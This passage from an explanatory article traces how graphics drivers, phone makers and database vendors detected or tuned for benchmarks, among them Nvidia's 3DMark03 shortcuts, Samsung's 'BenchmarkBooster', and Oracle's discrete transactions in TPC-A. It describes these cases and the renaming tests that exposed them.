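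The Register accepted that ATI had deliberately traded texture quality for speed, but defended the choice. It argued that Quake players make the same trade in the game's own settings, and that they would need to enlarge a screenshot to 400% to see the difference properly. It considered a graphics card and its driver one product, and ATI gave everyone the same driver. The Register would have sided with the critics if ATI had sent reviewers a better driver than it gave the public. In its view, anyone who disliked the result could buy a different card, and reviewers who judged a card by one game were themselves at fault.

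Unlike the buyers in most benchmark scandals, people who played Quake III on a Radeon 8500 did get the extra frames. But ATI had not told them about the driver's change, and they could not turn it off without editing the game's program file. Weinand thought the picture was visibly worse and published a screenshot to support this. Players who chose the game's best texture setting did not get it, and neither did reviewers who compared the card with an Nvidia card at what looked like equal settings.

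Carmack wrote that "making any automatic optimization based on a benchmark name is wrong" because people use a benchmark to predict how similar programs will run and have little interest in the benchmark itself.

ATI removed the change within weeks. Anand Lal Shimpi (2001), in *ATI's Radeon 8500*, reported on 14 November that the Radeon's image quality with the new driver matched the Nvidia GeForce3's, and that the Radeon trailed the GeForce3 by less than 4% in Quake III. ATI told him that its remaining optimisations now worked in every game built on the Quake III engine, including a new Wolfenstein game, where Nvidia led by 3%. ATI could apparently make the card competitive without the driver recognising the game by name.

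### The 3DMark03 audit

Real games had another weakness as benchmarks, which was that reviewers could rename them but couldn't easily look inside them or change how they behaved. Futuremark, which made the 3DMark series of graphics benchmarks, had the source code for its own test and special tools for examining it. In 2003 it used them to produce the most detailed public account of driver detection from that period.

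3DMark03 ran four scenes that imitated games, along with some narrower feature tests, and turned the results into one score. Graphics and processor companies helped specify and pay for it through a programme that gave members early versions. Nvidia had left that programme before the dispute and had publicly criticised the benchmark. Earlier that year, Nvidia had supplied drivers that it openly described as optimised for 3DMark03, and in response Futuremark stopped publishing scores from them, as TechSpot's *futuremark disabling certain nvidia driver results* reported.

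In May 2003 the website ExtremeTech tested Nvidia's driver version 44.03 and found that its 3DMark03 results didn't agree with the results from eight real games. ExtremeTech at first attributed the difference to shaders, which 3DMark03 used heavily and seven of the eight games did not. A closer look suggested that Nvidia was "cutting corners" in the driver, according to the passage quoted in Neowin's *nvidia caught cheating again*.

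A freely movable camera exposed the shortcuts. In the ordinary benchmark, the camera follows a fixed path, so every run shows the same pictures in the same order. Members of Futuremark's programme had a developer version that let them leave this path and look around. When they did so on Nvidia's cards, parts of the scenes were smeared or missing.

Futuremark's *Audit Report* followed on 23 May 2003 and identified eight detection mechanisms in versions 43.51 and 44.03 of Nvidia's Detonator FX driver.

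The card draws each frame in a hidden area of memory, the back buffer, and shows the frame only when it is complete. Before drawing a new frame, a program normally tells the card to clear the back buffer. The card can skip this step without anyone noticing if the new frame will cover every pixel. Otherwise, parts of the previous frame show through.

A clipping plane is an invisible boundary in the scene, and the card discards everything beyond it. Games use clipping planes legitimately, for example to avoid drawing what is below the surface of a lake.

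Of the two main types of shader, vertex shaders place the corners of each shape and pixel shaders colour each point.

| Part of 3DMark03 | What the driver recognised | What it then did |
|---|---|---|
| Loading screen | The way the benchmark draws it | Ignored the order to clear the back buffer |
| Game test 1 | A vertex shader | Unknown, but the frame rate fell when Futuremark blocked the detection |
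| Game test 2 | A vertex shader | Cleared the back buffer only when the standard camera showed outer space |
| Game test 3 | A vertex shader | Ignored the order to clear the back buffer |
| Game test 4 | The sky's vertex shader | Added two fixed clipping planes |
| Game test 4 | The water's pixel shader | Replaced it with a cheaper one |
| Game test 4 | The sky's pixel shader | Replaced it with a cheaper one |
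| Feature tests | Vertex and pixel shaders | Unknown, but one test ran at less than half the speed without it |

The second game test is probably the clearest evidence of intent. Part of it takes place in space, where nothing is drawn behind the stars to cover the previous frame. If the driver had never cleared the back buffer, the stars would have left visible smears in the normal benchmark. So the driver contained instructions to clear the buffer at the moments when the standard camera showed open space and to skip clearing at other times. With the free camera, a tester could stay outside the spaceship for the whole test and watch the smearing switch on and off.

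The clipping planes in the fourth test depended on the same knowledge. They cut away the sky just outside the standard camera's view, so the card had less sky to process and the normal picture looked the same. A tester who turned the free camera upwards saw the sky end abruptly. The shortcut was useless in a real game, where a player can look anywhere. SPEC later complained that Intel's compiler relied on knowledge of the benchmark's data, and the same complaint would apply here.

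Nvidia's replacement shaders still produced a complete image, but not quite the one Futuremark had asked for. Futuremark compared Nvidia's water with the output of other companies' cards and of the DirectX reference rasterizer, Microsoft's software for producing a correct image to check hardware against. Nvidia's water looked similar but not identical. On some systems, the water replacement alone more than doubled the frame rate early in the fourth test.

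Nvidia at first blamed the strange pictures on a driver bug, according to *Nvidia Cheating In Benchmark Results*, a forum summary of the ExtremeTech article. A bug can make a driver skip a clear command, but it's much harder to see how a bug could do so only when the standard camera wasn't looking at space.

### Swapping two registers

Futuremark did not need to rewrite its tests to defeat the detection. In most cases it was enough to swap two registers, the small storage slots in which a shader keeps its intermediate results. Here is an invented three-line vertex shader before and after such a swap:

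```
; before
mul r0, v0, c4      ; r0 = v0 * c4
add r1, r0, c5      ; r1 = r0 + c5
mov oPos, r1        ; output r1

; after
mul r1, v0, c4      ; r1 = v0 * c4
add r0, r1, c5      ; r0 = r1 + c5
mov oPos, r0        ; output r0
```

Both versions do the same arithmetic in the same order, so any card should run them equally fast. A driver with a faster way to do the calculation would speed up both. But a driver that compares the shader with a stored copy or checksum finds no match for the second version and runs it as written. Futuremark didn't say exactly how Nvidia's driver recognised the shader, but a trivial edit defeated it, which suggests a method like this.

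Futuremark put these changes into a new version of the benchmark, build 330. A GeForceFX 5900 Ultra, Nvidia's new top card, scored 5,806 points with the old version and 4,679 with the new one. Futuremark called this a 24.1% drop, which is a mistake. The score fell by 1,127 points, or 19.4% of 5,806. The figure of 24.1% is the amount by which the driver had inflated the true score:

5,806 / 4,679 ≈ 1.241

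GameSpot's *Nvidia accused of cheating in 3DMark 03* repeated the error and reported a 24% drop. In ZDNet's own tests, the scores of Nvidia's latest cards fell by 14% to 22% with the new version, according to Neowin's *Futuremark backs down on Nvidia cheat claims*. Futuremark's result therefore doesn't seem to depend on the machine it used for testing.

To check whether build 330 was simply a slower program, Futuremark ran it on competing cards, and their scores stayed within the 3% margin of error. It also claimed to have taken great care that none of its edits affected the picture or the speed. The test on competing cards is more reassuring, because outsiders could repeat it with the public version.

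According to Futuremark, the affected drivers were WHQL versions, meaning that Microsoft's test laboratory had certified them. Certification gave little assurance against cheating, because the laboratory checked drivers for bugs and ignored their speed. According to Chen's 2004 article, some vendors also kept dubious optimisations switched off until they had the certificate. Futuremark didn't accuse Nvidia of hiding optimisations in this way.

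### ATI's share

Futuremark also caught ATI with build 330, though on a much smaller scale. The Radeon 9800 Pro's total score fell by 1.9%, which was within the margin of error. But almost all of the fall came from the fourth game test, where the score fell by 8.2%, and Futuremark concluded that ATI's driver was detecting that test as well.

ATI admitted it within days. The Register's *ATI admits it 'optimised' drivers for 3DMark 03* quoted its spokesman Chris Evenden, who said the gain came from the fourth test's water and sky shaders. He said ATI had only reordered the instructions to suit its chip, and that its versions were "mathematically and functionally identical to Futuremark's" and produced the same picture at full precision. He argued that game developers did the same thing, so a test of gaming performance should allow it. But he accepted that such changes let people question benchmark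 results, and he promised that ATI would remove them, probably in its next driver release.

(The Register also wrote that Futuremark had caught both companies by renaming the benchmark's program file. It seems to have confused the case with Quake III, since Futuremark had described changes to the shaders and the loading screen.)

ATI had a reasonable case by Futuremark's own standard. The audit report distinguished cheats from legitimate optimisations by whether the card still produced exactly the picture the developer intended and did the same work. Reordered instructions pass that test if Evenden's description was accurate, and nobody seems to have shown that it wasn't. But ATI's driver sped up these two shaders and left equivalent ones alone, so 3DMark03 gave too high an estimate of how games would run. As The Register pointed out, ATI would almost certainly have kept quiet if Futuremark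 hadn't found the code.

### How Futuremark withdrew the word "cheat"

Nvidia did not admit anything. A representative told GameSpot that the company wasn't in Futuremark's programme, which he said cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so it had no chance to work with Futuremark on the shaders. "We don't know what they did," he said, but he added that Futuremark seemed to have deliberately tried to make Nvidia's products look bad.

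Futuremark denied that it was taking revenge for Nvidia's departure, and the ATI finding supports that to some extent. But a benchmark company that depends partly on fees from the companies it tests has reasons to be careful with all of them.

In early June, Futuremark and Nvidia issued a joint press release. In its part, reproduced by the German site Hartware, Futuremark said it now had a deeper understanding of the situation and that Nvidia's driver design was "an application specific optimization and not a cheat". Its main reason was that graphics chips had become programmable and now differed so much that each had its own best way of running a given shader. Futuremark already allowed for such differences in PCMark2002, a processor benchmark with separately compiled tests for AMD's and Intel's chips. 3DMark03 had no such variants, and Futuremark said it would consider them for future benchmarks.

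Nvidia said it routinely worked with game developers to tune their shaders for its cards and would have liked to do the same for 3DMark03. Both companies called for clear industry rules on developing and using benchmarks.

The Register's *FutureMark* explained that ATI's best chip calculated colours with 24-bit numbers, while Nvidia's could use 32-bit, 16-bit or coarser 12-bit numbers, but not 24-bit ones. Carmack had recently written that no mode allowed an exact comparison between the two. A shader that required high precision would make Nvidia's chip use 32 bits, a third more than ATI's. A game developer who knew this could ask for 16 bits wherever the eye wouldn't notice, and Nvidia's engineers were presumably doing something similar when they replaced Futuremark's shaders.

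This is a serious defence of the replaced shaders, but not of the clipping planes or the skipped clear commands. Those had nothing to do with numerical precision and worked only because the camera followed a known path, so no game developer could have adopted them. The companies did not discuss them in the published statement. Futuremark withdrew the word "cheat" but did not retract any of its technical findings. It also kept build 330 and repeated that 3DMark03 did not allow changes to the workload.

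The Register suspected, without offering proof, that Futuremark couldn't afford a long fight with a company of Nvidia's size and that lawyers on both sides had won concessions. Futuremark later announced that Nvidia had joined its benchmark development programme after the dispute. Futuremark also published guidelines for drivers, which HEXUS's *Futuremark Publishes Guidelines for Driver Optimizations* described as favouring general optimisations over those for a single program.

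The market analyst Dean McCarron told GameSpot that the affair would matter little to serious players, who looked up results for the games they wanted to play. He thought overall scores had more influence on less sophisticated buyers.

### Intel moves the work to the processor

Six years later, AMD told Futuremark that an Intel driver was treating the newer 3DMark Vantage as a special case. The Tech Report, a hardware review site, tested this on a computer with Intel's G41 chipset, which has built-in graphics. *Intel graphics drivers employ questionable 3DMark Vantage optimizations* (2009) compares the benchmark's scores before and after the testers renamed 3DMarkVantage.exe to 3DMarkVintage.exe. Under its real name, the benchmark gave a total score 37% higher, a graphics score 46% higher, and a processor score nearly 10% lower.

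A log of processor activity showed that the processor was much busier during the graphics tests when the benchmark had its real name, so the driver was evidently giving the processor some of the work that the graphics hardware normally did. TechPowerUp reported that image quality did not suffer. Intel's method still did all the work, whereas Nvidia's clipping planes skipped some of it, but it made the graphics score depend on the processor.

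According to extracts that MODEL3 posted to a forum, Intel replied that its driver was designed so that when a workload overloaded the graphics hardware, "the CPU can assist with DX10 geometry processing to enhance overall performance". Intel named 3DMark Vantage as one such workload, along with Crysis and several other games. The Tech Report tested this by renaming Crysis Warhead to Crisis.exe. The game ran nearly 50% faster under its real name, so its players did benefit, but they still got only 15 frames per second at the lowest level of detail.

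The Tech Report also ran both programs on a computer with AMD's competing 785G chipset, and TechPowerUp reproduced the scores.

| Chipset | 3DMark Vantage score | Crysis Warhead, frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Intel G41, programs under their real names | 2,931 | 15 |
| Intel G41, programs renamed | 2,132 | a little over 10 |
| AMD 785G | 2,161 | 30 |

With 3DMark renamed, the two chipsets scored almost the same. With the real name, Intel's chipset led by 36%. Yet it ran Crysis at half the speed of AMD's, even though Crysis was also on Intel's list. A buyer who went by the 3DMark score would have picked the slower chipset for Crysis.

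Renaming also undermines Intel's explanation, because the file name would have made no difference if the driver had only measured when the graphics hardware was overloaded. Intel's defenders in the forum said the company had been open about this. A support page that Intel published in August 2007 listed the programs for which its drivers moved such work to the processor, including three versions of 3DMark. Intel said it had tested the programs and chosen those that ran faster this way. One defender argued that 3DMark is meant to rate a whole computer, so a buyer has no reason to care which chip does the work.

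A critic in the same thread answered that the benchmark would then reflect a couple of dozen games and mislead buyers about hundreds of others. Another participant posted part of a settings file from the driver, which supports his numbers. One of its lists had 25 program names, most of them games and four of them Futuremark benchmarks. In any case, Futuremark's rules for 3DMark Vantage made no exception for this. They prohibited drivers from detecting the program and changing its workload.

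Techgage's *is intel cheating for higher 3dmark scores* reported that Nvidia had recently done the reverse of Intel, with a driver that let the graphics card take over processor work in the same benchmark. This raised processor scores to levels that no processor of the time could reach on its own.

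## How did phone makers raise clock speeds for benchmark apps?

Intel's graphics driver moved work from one chip to another when it detected a benchmark's file name. Phone makers used the name more simply, to run benchmarks at clock speeds that ordinary apps seldom or never got. The phones still did all of a benchmark's work and gave the right answers.

### How a phone picks its clock speed

A phone seldom holds its top clock frequency for long, because the power that a chip draws grows roughly in proportion to the frequency and to the square of the chip's voltage:

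power ∝ frequency × voltage²

Higher frequencies usually need a higher voltage, so the last bit of speed takes the most extra power. If voltage has to rise in proportion to frequency, a 10.8% increase in clock speed raises power draw by about 36% (1.108³ ≈ 1.36), and nearly all of that extra power becomes heat.

A part of the phone's software called the governor raises the clock frequency when the processor is busy, lowers it when there is little to do, and can switch off whole cores. On Samsung's Galaxy Note 3 of 2013, three of the four cores were off when the phone was idle and the fourth ran at 300 megahertz, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Accused of Manipulating Benchmarks Again*. The top speed was 2.3 gigahertz. The phone also lowers the frequency when the chip gets too hot.

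Every Android app has a package name that identifies it to the system, such as com.primatelabs.geekbench for the benchmark Geekbench. A maker who wants to favour benchmarks needs only a list of these names and a few lines of code. Here is an invented example, which runs whenever the user opens an app:

```c
if (on_list(package_name)) {
    min_clock  = max_clock;      /* never slow down */
    heat_limit = raised_limit;   /* stay fast for longer */
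} else {
    min_clock  = normal_min;
    heat_limit = normal_limit;
}
```

The first change saves the time the governor would need to notice the load and react. The second matters more in long tests, which would otherwise heat the chip until it slowed down.

### The Galaxy S4's "BenchmarkBooster"

In the summer of 2013 AndreiF, a member of the Beyond3D forum, claimed that Samsung's Galaxy S4 allowed only certain benchmarks to use its highest graphics clock. Klug and Shimpi (2013), in *Looking at CPU/GPU Benchmark Optimizations in Galaxy S 4*, checked the claim for the review site AnandTech on international models with Samsung's own Exynos chip. They used a command that reports the phone's current graphics clock. The clock ran at 480 megahertz in every game they tried, including the most demanding ones, and at 532 megahertz in the benchmarks GLBenchmark 2.5.1, AnTuTu and Quadrant.

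GLBenchmark's next version had a new name, GFXBench 2.7.0, and the phone ran it at 480 megahertz, like the games. Its maker, Kishonti, confirmed that the low-level tests in the two versions were identical, so the change of name accidentally tested whether the phone was giving the old version special treatment. Over five runs, the phone drew an average of 43.2 million triangles a second in the old version and 37.9 million in the new one. The old version's result was 13.9% higher, though its graphics clock was only 10.8% faster. The processor may account for the rest, because the phone gave it special treatment too.

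The Exynos chip had four fast processor cores and four low-power ones. With GLBenchmark 2.5.1 open, the phone used the fast cores and kept them at 1.2 gigahertz or higher, even while the benchmark was idle at its menu. With GFXBench 2.7.0, it used the low-power cores at 500 megahertz. Galaxy S4 models with a Qualcomm chip switched on every core at the maximum frequency as soon as one of the favoured benchmarks opened. Any app could reach these processor speeds if it put enough load on the chip, but no game could get the 532-megahertz graphics clock.

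Klug and Shimpi traced the behaviour to a system app called TwDVFSApp. It contained the text "BenchmarkBooster" and the names of Quadrant, AnTuTu, Benchmark Pi and the free version of Linpack, but not the paid version. The phone also boosted GLBenchmark 2.5.1, which was not on the list. The value in a file called boost_mode changed from 0 to 1 when one of these benchmarks started and back to 0 when it closed.

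Samsung replied a day later in a statement printed in *Update on GPU Optimizations in Galaxy S 4* (Shimpi and Klug, 2013). It said the phone's maximum graphics clock was 533 megahertz, but the phone lowered this to 480 for some games that might overload it during long sessions. Apps that people usually ran in full-screen mode could use the full speed, including Samsung's browser, gallery, camera, video player and "certain benchmarking apps". Samsung said the different limits "were not intended to improve certain benchmark results".

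Shimpi and Klug tested this as well.

| App | Highest graphics clock seen |
|---|---|
| Browser, gallery, video player | 266 MHz |
| Modern Combat 4, a game | 480 MHz |
| Camera | 532 MHz, for no more than a second |
| AnTuTu, a benchmark | 532 MHz |

The camera reached the top clock only when Shimpi and Klug switched quickly between its live filters. None of Samsung's own apps set boost_mode to 1. Shimpi and Klug concluded that the setting probably raised the heat limits, which would let a benchmark hold 532 megahertz for a whole test.

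They agreed with Samsung that limiting clock speeds in games made sense, since heat and battery life matter to someone who plays for an hour. But people run graphics benchmarks largely to find out how well a phone will play games, and games were the apps Samsung had limited.

In the comments on AnandTech, one reader argued that Samsung hadn't inflated anything because the chip really did run that fast. Another replied that a seller could say the same about a PC whose expensive processor he had slowed to the speed of a cheap one. Klug and Shimpi wanted Samsung either to let users turn on the fast mode for any app or to remove it.

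### A survey of thirteen devices

The processor trick was common. In October 2013, *They're (Almost) All Dirty* (Shimpi and Klug, 2013) reported whether each of 13 devices recognised each of seven benchmarks and immediately set its processor to maximum frequency with all cores on.

| Device | Benchmarks boosted, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Samsung Galaxy Note 3 | 6 |
| Samsung Galaxy Note 10.1 (2014 edition) | 6 |
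| HTC One | 4 |
| HTC One mini | 4 |
| Samsung Galaxy S4 (Qualcomm chip) | 3 |
| Samsung Galaxy Tab 3 10.1 | 2 |
| LG G2 | 2 |
| ASUS Padfone Infinity | 2 |
| Motorola Moto X and RAZR i | 0 |
| Google Nexus 4 and Nexus 7 | 0 |
| Nvidia Shield | 0 |

All eight devices that raised clock speeds for any benchmark did so for AnTuTu. Shimpi and Klug's article is inconsistent about GFXBench 2.7, which its table marks as boosted on both HTC phones but its text describes as a benchmark nobody had targeted. They wrote that every maker they had worked with, except Apple and Motorola, had shipped at least one device that boosted benchmarks. They didn't blame the chip suppliers. They knew that Intel opposed the practice, yet a Samsung tablet with an Intel chip was on the list.

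The gains were small. Shimpi and Klug ran the same AndEBench test on the Note 3 with two versions of the app, one of which the phone didn't recognise, and found a difference of 4.4%. Part of that came from different compiler settings. When they renamed Basemark X, a graphics test, the Note 3's frame rate fell from 16.0 to 15.5 frames a second on the screen. When the phone drew the pictures without showing them, the rate fell from 13.5 to 12.3, so the recognised version was 10% faster. They could not explain why this gap was so much larger.

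They estimated that the boost raised scores by up to 5% on processor tests and somewhat under 10% on graphics tests. A demanding benchmark pushes the clock to its maximum anyway, so the boost saves only the time the governor would take to get there. Heat limits also still applied. After a few runs of AndEBench, the Qualcomm Galaxy S4 dropped below 1.7 gigahertz for a fairly long time, with or without the boost.

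Ars Technica tested the Samsung Galaxy Note 3 with a copy of the Geekbench 3 app renamed "Stealthbench". The phone held all four cores at 2.3 gigahertz for the original app but ran the renamed copy like any other app, according to International Business Times' *Samsung Galaxy Note 3 Specs*. TechSpot's *Samsung caught inflating benchmarks on the Galaxy Note 3 again* put the gain at around 20%.

This is at least four times as much as Shimpi and Klug found on processor tests. Benchmark design probably explains some of the difference. Shimpi and Klug pointed out that the boost could add up in a test that repeats many tiny loops, because the clock would otherwise have to climb repeatedly.

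In a statement to CNET UK, reprinted in BGR's *Samsung*, Samsung denied trying to exaggerate benchmark results and said the Note 3 raised its clock speeds "when running features that demand substantial performance". The Stealthbench test is strong evidence against that explanation, because Stealthbench demanded exactly as much performance as Geekbench and didn't get the boost.

AnTuTu, a benchmark maker, soon took up the renaming test itself. Its *Did Samsung Cheat on Us?* announced a special edition of the app that phones would not recognise as a benchmark. Geekbench's developers instead built a detector for boosting into their app, which attached a report to every result that users uploaded. Geekbench's *Combatting Benchmark Boosting* (2014) analysed thousands of these reports and named ten devices that boosted, five from Samsung and five from Sony. All ten began boosting with Android 4.3,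 and Geekbench dropped their results on that version from its chart.

The Galaxy S4 was among the ten, although Shimpi and Klug had found a few months earlier that it did not raise its clock speed for Geekbench 3. Either the phones they tested had older software or Samsung had since added to its list of benchmark apps. Shimpi and Klug had noticed that such lists grew over time, so makers' software teams had to keep adding benchmarks as reviewers adopted them. Samsung removed the boost in its update to Android 4.4.

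### OnePlus, Huawei and MediaTek

After 2014 the practice seemed to be dying out. *Benchmark Cheating Strikes Back* (Serrafero and Zimmerman, 2017) attributed this to bad publicity and better benchmarks. Several benchmarks now ran longer, so a phone that started at full speed would overheat and slow down before the end.

Their own article showed that the practice had not died out completely. They had noticed odd processor behaviour on the OnePlus 3T after a software update, and a copy of its system software contained the names of six benchmarks. Primate Labs, which makes Geekbench, built them a disguised version of it called "Bob's Mini Golf Putt".

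| OnePlus 3T | Disguised Geekbench 4 | Ordinary Geekbench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Time economical cores spent at top speed | 29.7% | 86.8% |
| Time fast cores spent at top speed | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Score, one core | 1,972 | 2,041 |
| Score, all cores | 4,723 | 4,910 |

The scores rose by only 3.5% and 4.0%. The boost mostly affected the four low-power cores, which together did about as much work in Geekbench as one fast core. Serrafero and Zimmerman wondered whether OnePlus had chosen these cores to avoid attention, since anyone looking for a boost would check the fast cores first.

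OnePlus said it had introduced the mechanism to make graphically demanding games run better, according to PhoneArena's *OnePlus reportedly cheated on AnTuTu and Geekbench benchmark tests*. The company promised to keep the mechanism for games but stop triggering it for benchmarks.

Less than five months later it launched the OnePlus 5, which recognised the same benchmarks. XDA Developers, the Android site that had published the earlier investigation, found the boost in a phone that OnePlus had supplied for review. During Geekbench 4, the low-power cores were at their maximum of 1.9 gigahertz in 95% of readings, taken every tenth of a second. During a disguised copy of the app, they were at that speed in 24.4% of readings. The boost didn't raise the single-core score, but it raised the multi-core score by about 5% on average and 6.5% at most, enough to put the phone ahead of others with the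 same chip.

The phone stayed fairly cool in Geekbench, but its surface passed 50°C in a long graphics test from GFXBench, which was also on the list. The reviewer had rarely seen a phone get that hot, because other phones slowed down first.

OnePlus did not promise to stop this time. It said it wanted users to see "the true performance of the OnePlus 5", that it wasn't running the chip beyond its rated speed, and that the phone entered a similar state when launching any app. A second statement said "nor do we set a CPU frequency floor". XDA accepted this, although earlier in the same article it had described the minimum frequency of the low-power cores jumping to the maximum.

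XDA also came to believe that OnePlus had acted without malice and wanted to show what the hardware could do. But the phone reserved this "true performance" for apps on a list that OnePlus controlled, and a user who wanted the same speed in a game had no way to turn it on. In January, XDA had suggested that OnePlus add a setting for this, as Klug and Shimpi had suggested to Samsung, but OnePlus still hadn't done so.

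XDA's January investigation had cleared Google, HTC, Xiaomi, Huawei, Honor and Sony, at least for the time being (The Next Web, 2017). In September 2018 AnandTech reported that recent Huawei phones, and some from its sister brand Honor, raised their power limits when they recognised a graphics benchmark by name. UL, which had bought Futuremark, tested several of them with a private version of 3DMark. The phones scored up to 47% higher on the public version, and UL removed four models from its rankings. These gains were far larger than those of 2013, presumably because graphics tests reach the power limit and stay there, so raising it helps throughout.

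Huawei pointed out that its Chinese competitors did the same. It also said that it would open its "Performance Mode" to users in the next version of its software, a remedy that reviewers had been proposing since the Galaxy S4. Offering a mode that users can switch on for any app is a much better defence than OnePlus's, but Huawei's phones had earned their existing scores in a mode that their owners couldn't select.

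In April 2020 AnandTech found a similar list in phones with MediaTek chips from several makers. The common factor was the software MediaTek supplied with its chips. An Oppo phone scored 30% higher on the general-purpose benchmark PCMark than on a disguised version of it, and 75% higher on one subtest. MediaTek replied that other companies also showed their chips' full capabilities in benchmarks. In 2013 Shimpi and Klug had treated boosting as a decision of the phone makers alone, but a maker using MediaTek's software could end up with boosted scores without writing any of the code.

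### Slowing everything else

A maker can also widen the gap between benchmarks and other apps by slowing the other apps down. Serrafero and Zimmerman tested a second phone in 2017, the Meizu Pro 6, which switched off some of its cores whenever no benchmark was running. It scored 1,594 for one core and 5,092 for all cores in Geekbench, but 822 and 3,168 in the disguised version. The ordinary scores therefore overstated the phone's speed in other apps by 94% and 61%, compared with about 4% on the OnePlus 3T. Meizu had earlier argued that turning off cores saved power and reduced heat. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the phone exempted benchmarks. Meizu didn't reply to questions about the later test.

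Slowing down particular programs isn't suspicious in itself. Klug and Shimpi recalled that graphics-card makers had lowered clock speeds to keep cards from overheating when running FurMark, a test program designed to make a card draw as much power as possible.

In July 2021, AnandTech found that the OnePlus 9 Pro kept many popular apps, including the Chrome browser, off its fastest core but let benchmarks use it. OnePlus said it had matched the most popular apps to the power they needed, to reduce heat and save battery. Geekbench removed the OnePlus 9 models from its chart.

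In early 2022, Korean users examined Samsung's Game Optimizing Service and found a list of about 10,000 apps, many of which had nothing to do with games. Popular benchmarks were not on it. When one tester gave 3DMark the package name of the game Genshin Impact, its frame rate fell by more than half. This was the renaming test in reverse, since the false name slowed the benchmark by making it look like a game.

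Samsung said the service controlled the phone's temperature during games and did not manage the performance of other apps. It promised an update that would let users put performance first. Geekbench treated the service as benchmark manipulation and removed four generations of Galaxy S phones, from the S10 to the S22.

Whether a phone speeds up the benchmark or slows down the game, the buyer sees a score that is too high to predict game performance. Slowing down the game is somewhat easier for the maker to defend, because it keeps the phone cooler and extends battery life, and the benchmark runs exactly as the hardware allows. Samsung could have kept those benefits and avoided the misleading scores by applying the same limits to 3DMark that it applied to Genshin Impact.

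### The Galaxy S4 lawsuit

Daniel Norcia, who bought a Galaxy S4, sued Samsung in California in 2014 on behalf of other owners. According to TechSpot, Samsung argued that it had no legal duty to disclose the benchmark code because it only had to tell the public about matters such as security problems. After years of litigation, Norcia's only remaining claim was that Samsung had acted unfairly by not disclosing the boost. Samsung settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to Top Class Actions' *Samsung Galaxy Smartphone Speed Class Action Settlement*, so no court decided whether boosting a benchmark was unlawful.

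Judge James Donato set out the settlement terms in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Final Approval, Attorneys' Fees and Costs, and Incentive Award* (2021). Samsung paid $2.8 million into a fund, and anyone who had bought a 16-gigabyte Galaxy S4 in California between April and July 2013 could claim up to $10. The two sides based this amount on the price of the processor, about $20, and agreed that half of that was fair compensation for a boost they described as lasting 10 to 11 milliseconds.

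About 367,000 people qualified for a payment from Samsung's fund, and 7,468 of them, roughly 2%, filed a claim. If the fund paid every claim in full, buyers received less than $75,000 in total. The lawyers got $840,000 in fees and about $101,000 in expenses, Norcia got $3,000, and the administrator could charge up to $155,500 in additional costs. The remaining $1.6 million or so went to a technology law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley.

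News reports often gave the value of the settlement as $13.4 million. That figure included $10.6 million for an injunction, which Norcia's lawyers had counted when they asked for $1.4 million in fees. Judge Donato refused to include it because their expert had estimated what Samsung gained from the alleged scheme, not what buyers would gain from the injunction.

The injunction required Samsung, for three years, to obtain confirmation that its new phones did not come with software that "detects and boosts the performance scores from benchmarking applications". The Game Optimizing Service became a scandal about eight months after Donato approved these terms. On a plain reading, the terms did not cover the service because it did not boost anything.

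## What happened with databases, browsers and software libraries?

Phone makers needed lists of app names to detect benchmarks because other people ran the tests. Database companies run most published tests themselves, so they can turn on whichever features give the best score.

### Oracle's discrete transactions

A transaction is a group of database changes that must happen completely or not at all. In the mid-1980s sellers advertised transaction rates from two loosely supervised tests, often leaving out requirements that would have lowered their scores. Eight companies formed the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in August 1988 to stop this, according to *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998), written by the council's administrator. Its first benchmark, TPC-A, followed in November 1989 and imitates customers making deposits and withdrawals at a bank.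 Each transaction changes the records for an account, a teller and a branch, and adds a line to a history table. The score is the number of these transactions per second, and 90% of them must finish within two seconds.

In June 1992 Oracle (1992) announced that its new version, Oracle7, had processed 107.28 transactions per second on a Sun server, and said no database vendor had done better on that machine. Two months later Charles Levine of Tandem, a competitor, drew attention to a new feature behind such scores in *Oracle TPC Benchmarks and "discrete transactions"* (1992).

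When an ordinary Oracle transaction changes a record, the database saves the old value as undo information. It can then reverse the transaction if something goes wrong, and a long report can show the data as it stood when the report began, even if other users have changed it since. Oracle advertised this ability to mix long reports with constant updates.

A discrete transaction holds back its changes until it is complete and saves no undo information. This reduces the work but can make long-running reports fail. Suppose a bank starts a ten-minute report on all its accounts, and a discrete transaction records a deposit in the third minute. When the report reaches that part of the table, it needs the old value, which no longer exists, so it stops with the error "snapshot too old".

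Levine listed other limits. A discrete transaction could not see its own changes or span several databases. It also could not touch the same block of storage twice, so a programmer had to know how the database arranged its records on disk. Even TPC-A needed a workaround, because its bank transaction has to return the new account balance, which a discrete transaction couldn't read. The testers used a trigger, which is code that the database runs automatically after a change.

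On the same VAX computer, the rate on TPC-B, the bank test without terminals or a network, rose from 153 transactions per second with Oracle 6 to 315 with Oracle7. Levine attributed only part of the gain to discrete transactions, because Oracle had also changed how the benchmark looked up accounts and, he assumed, made the database faster in general. He gave no figure for discrete transactions alone.

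The argument reached the press in April 1993, when the Standish Group, a small consulting firm, accused Oracle of having built the feature only to inflate its TPC-A results. According to Tech Monitor, the firm said the feature kept just enough of Oracle's safeguards to pass the test. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment (DEC) had also published Oracle7 results that used the feature. Oracle claimed defamation and trade libel, and said it had followed the TPC's rules and used an option suited to customers who specialise in transaction processing. Tech Monitor also reported a rumour that Tandem was funding Standish, which is a reason for caution about the accusers' motives, but Oracle's own manual confirmed most of the limits that Levine had listed.

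One of the best defences of Oracle came from another competitor, Hal Berenson, who worked on DEC's database, Rdb. In *Re: Oracle threatens to sue Standish over an article* (1993), he wrote that Oracle's results fully complied with the rules and that the TPC had rejected the one challenge to them. He doubted that anyone could write a workable ban on benchmark specials, which are performance methods tuned so narrowly to a benchmark that they don't reasonably help independent real programs. Rdb also had features that suited only a few customers, and he asked how many customers a vendor would have to produce to prove that a feature was genuine. He thought people objected mainly because discrete transactions were so unlike the rest of Oracle that its customers were unlikely to use them.

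Berenson also credited competition over TPC-A and TPC-B with improving simple queries, recovery and disk access about tenfold since 1987, which had benefited nearly every customer. By 1993 the vendors had "cracked" both tests, and he wanted the TPC to retire them. Shanley's figures fit this view. The best TPC-A score rose from 33 to 3,692 transactions per second, about 111-fold. Shanley attributed this partly to real improvements in hardware and software, and partly to a poorly tuned first result and to vendors learning how to score well on the test.

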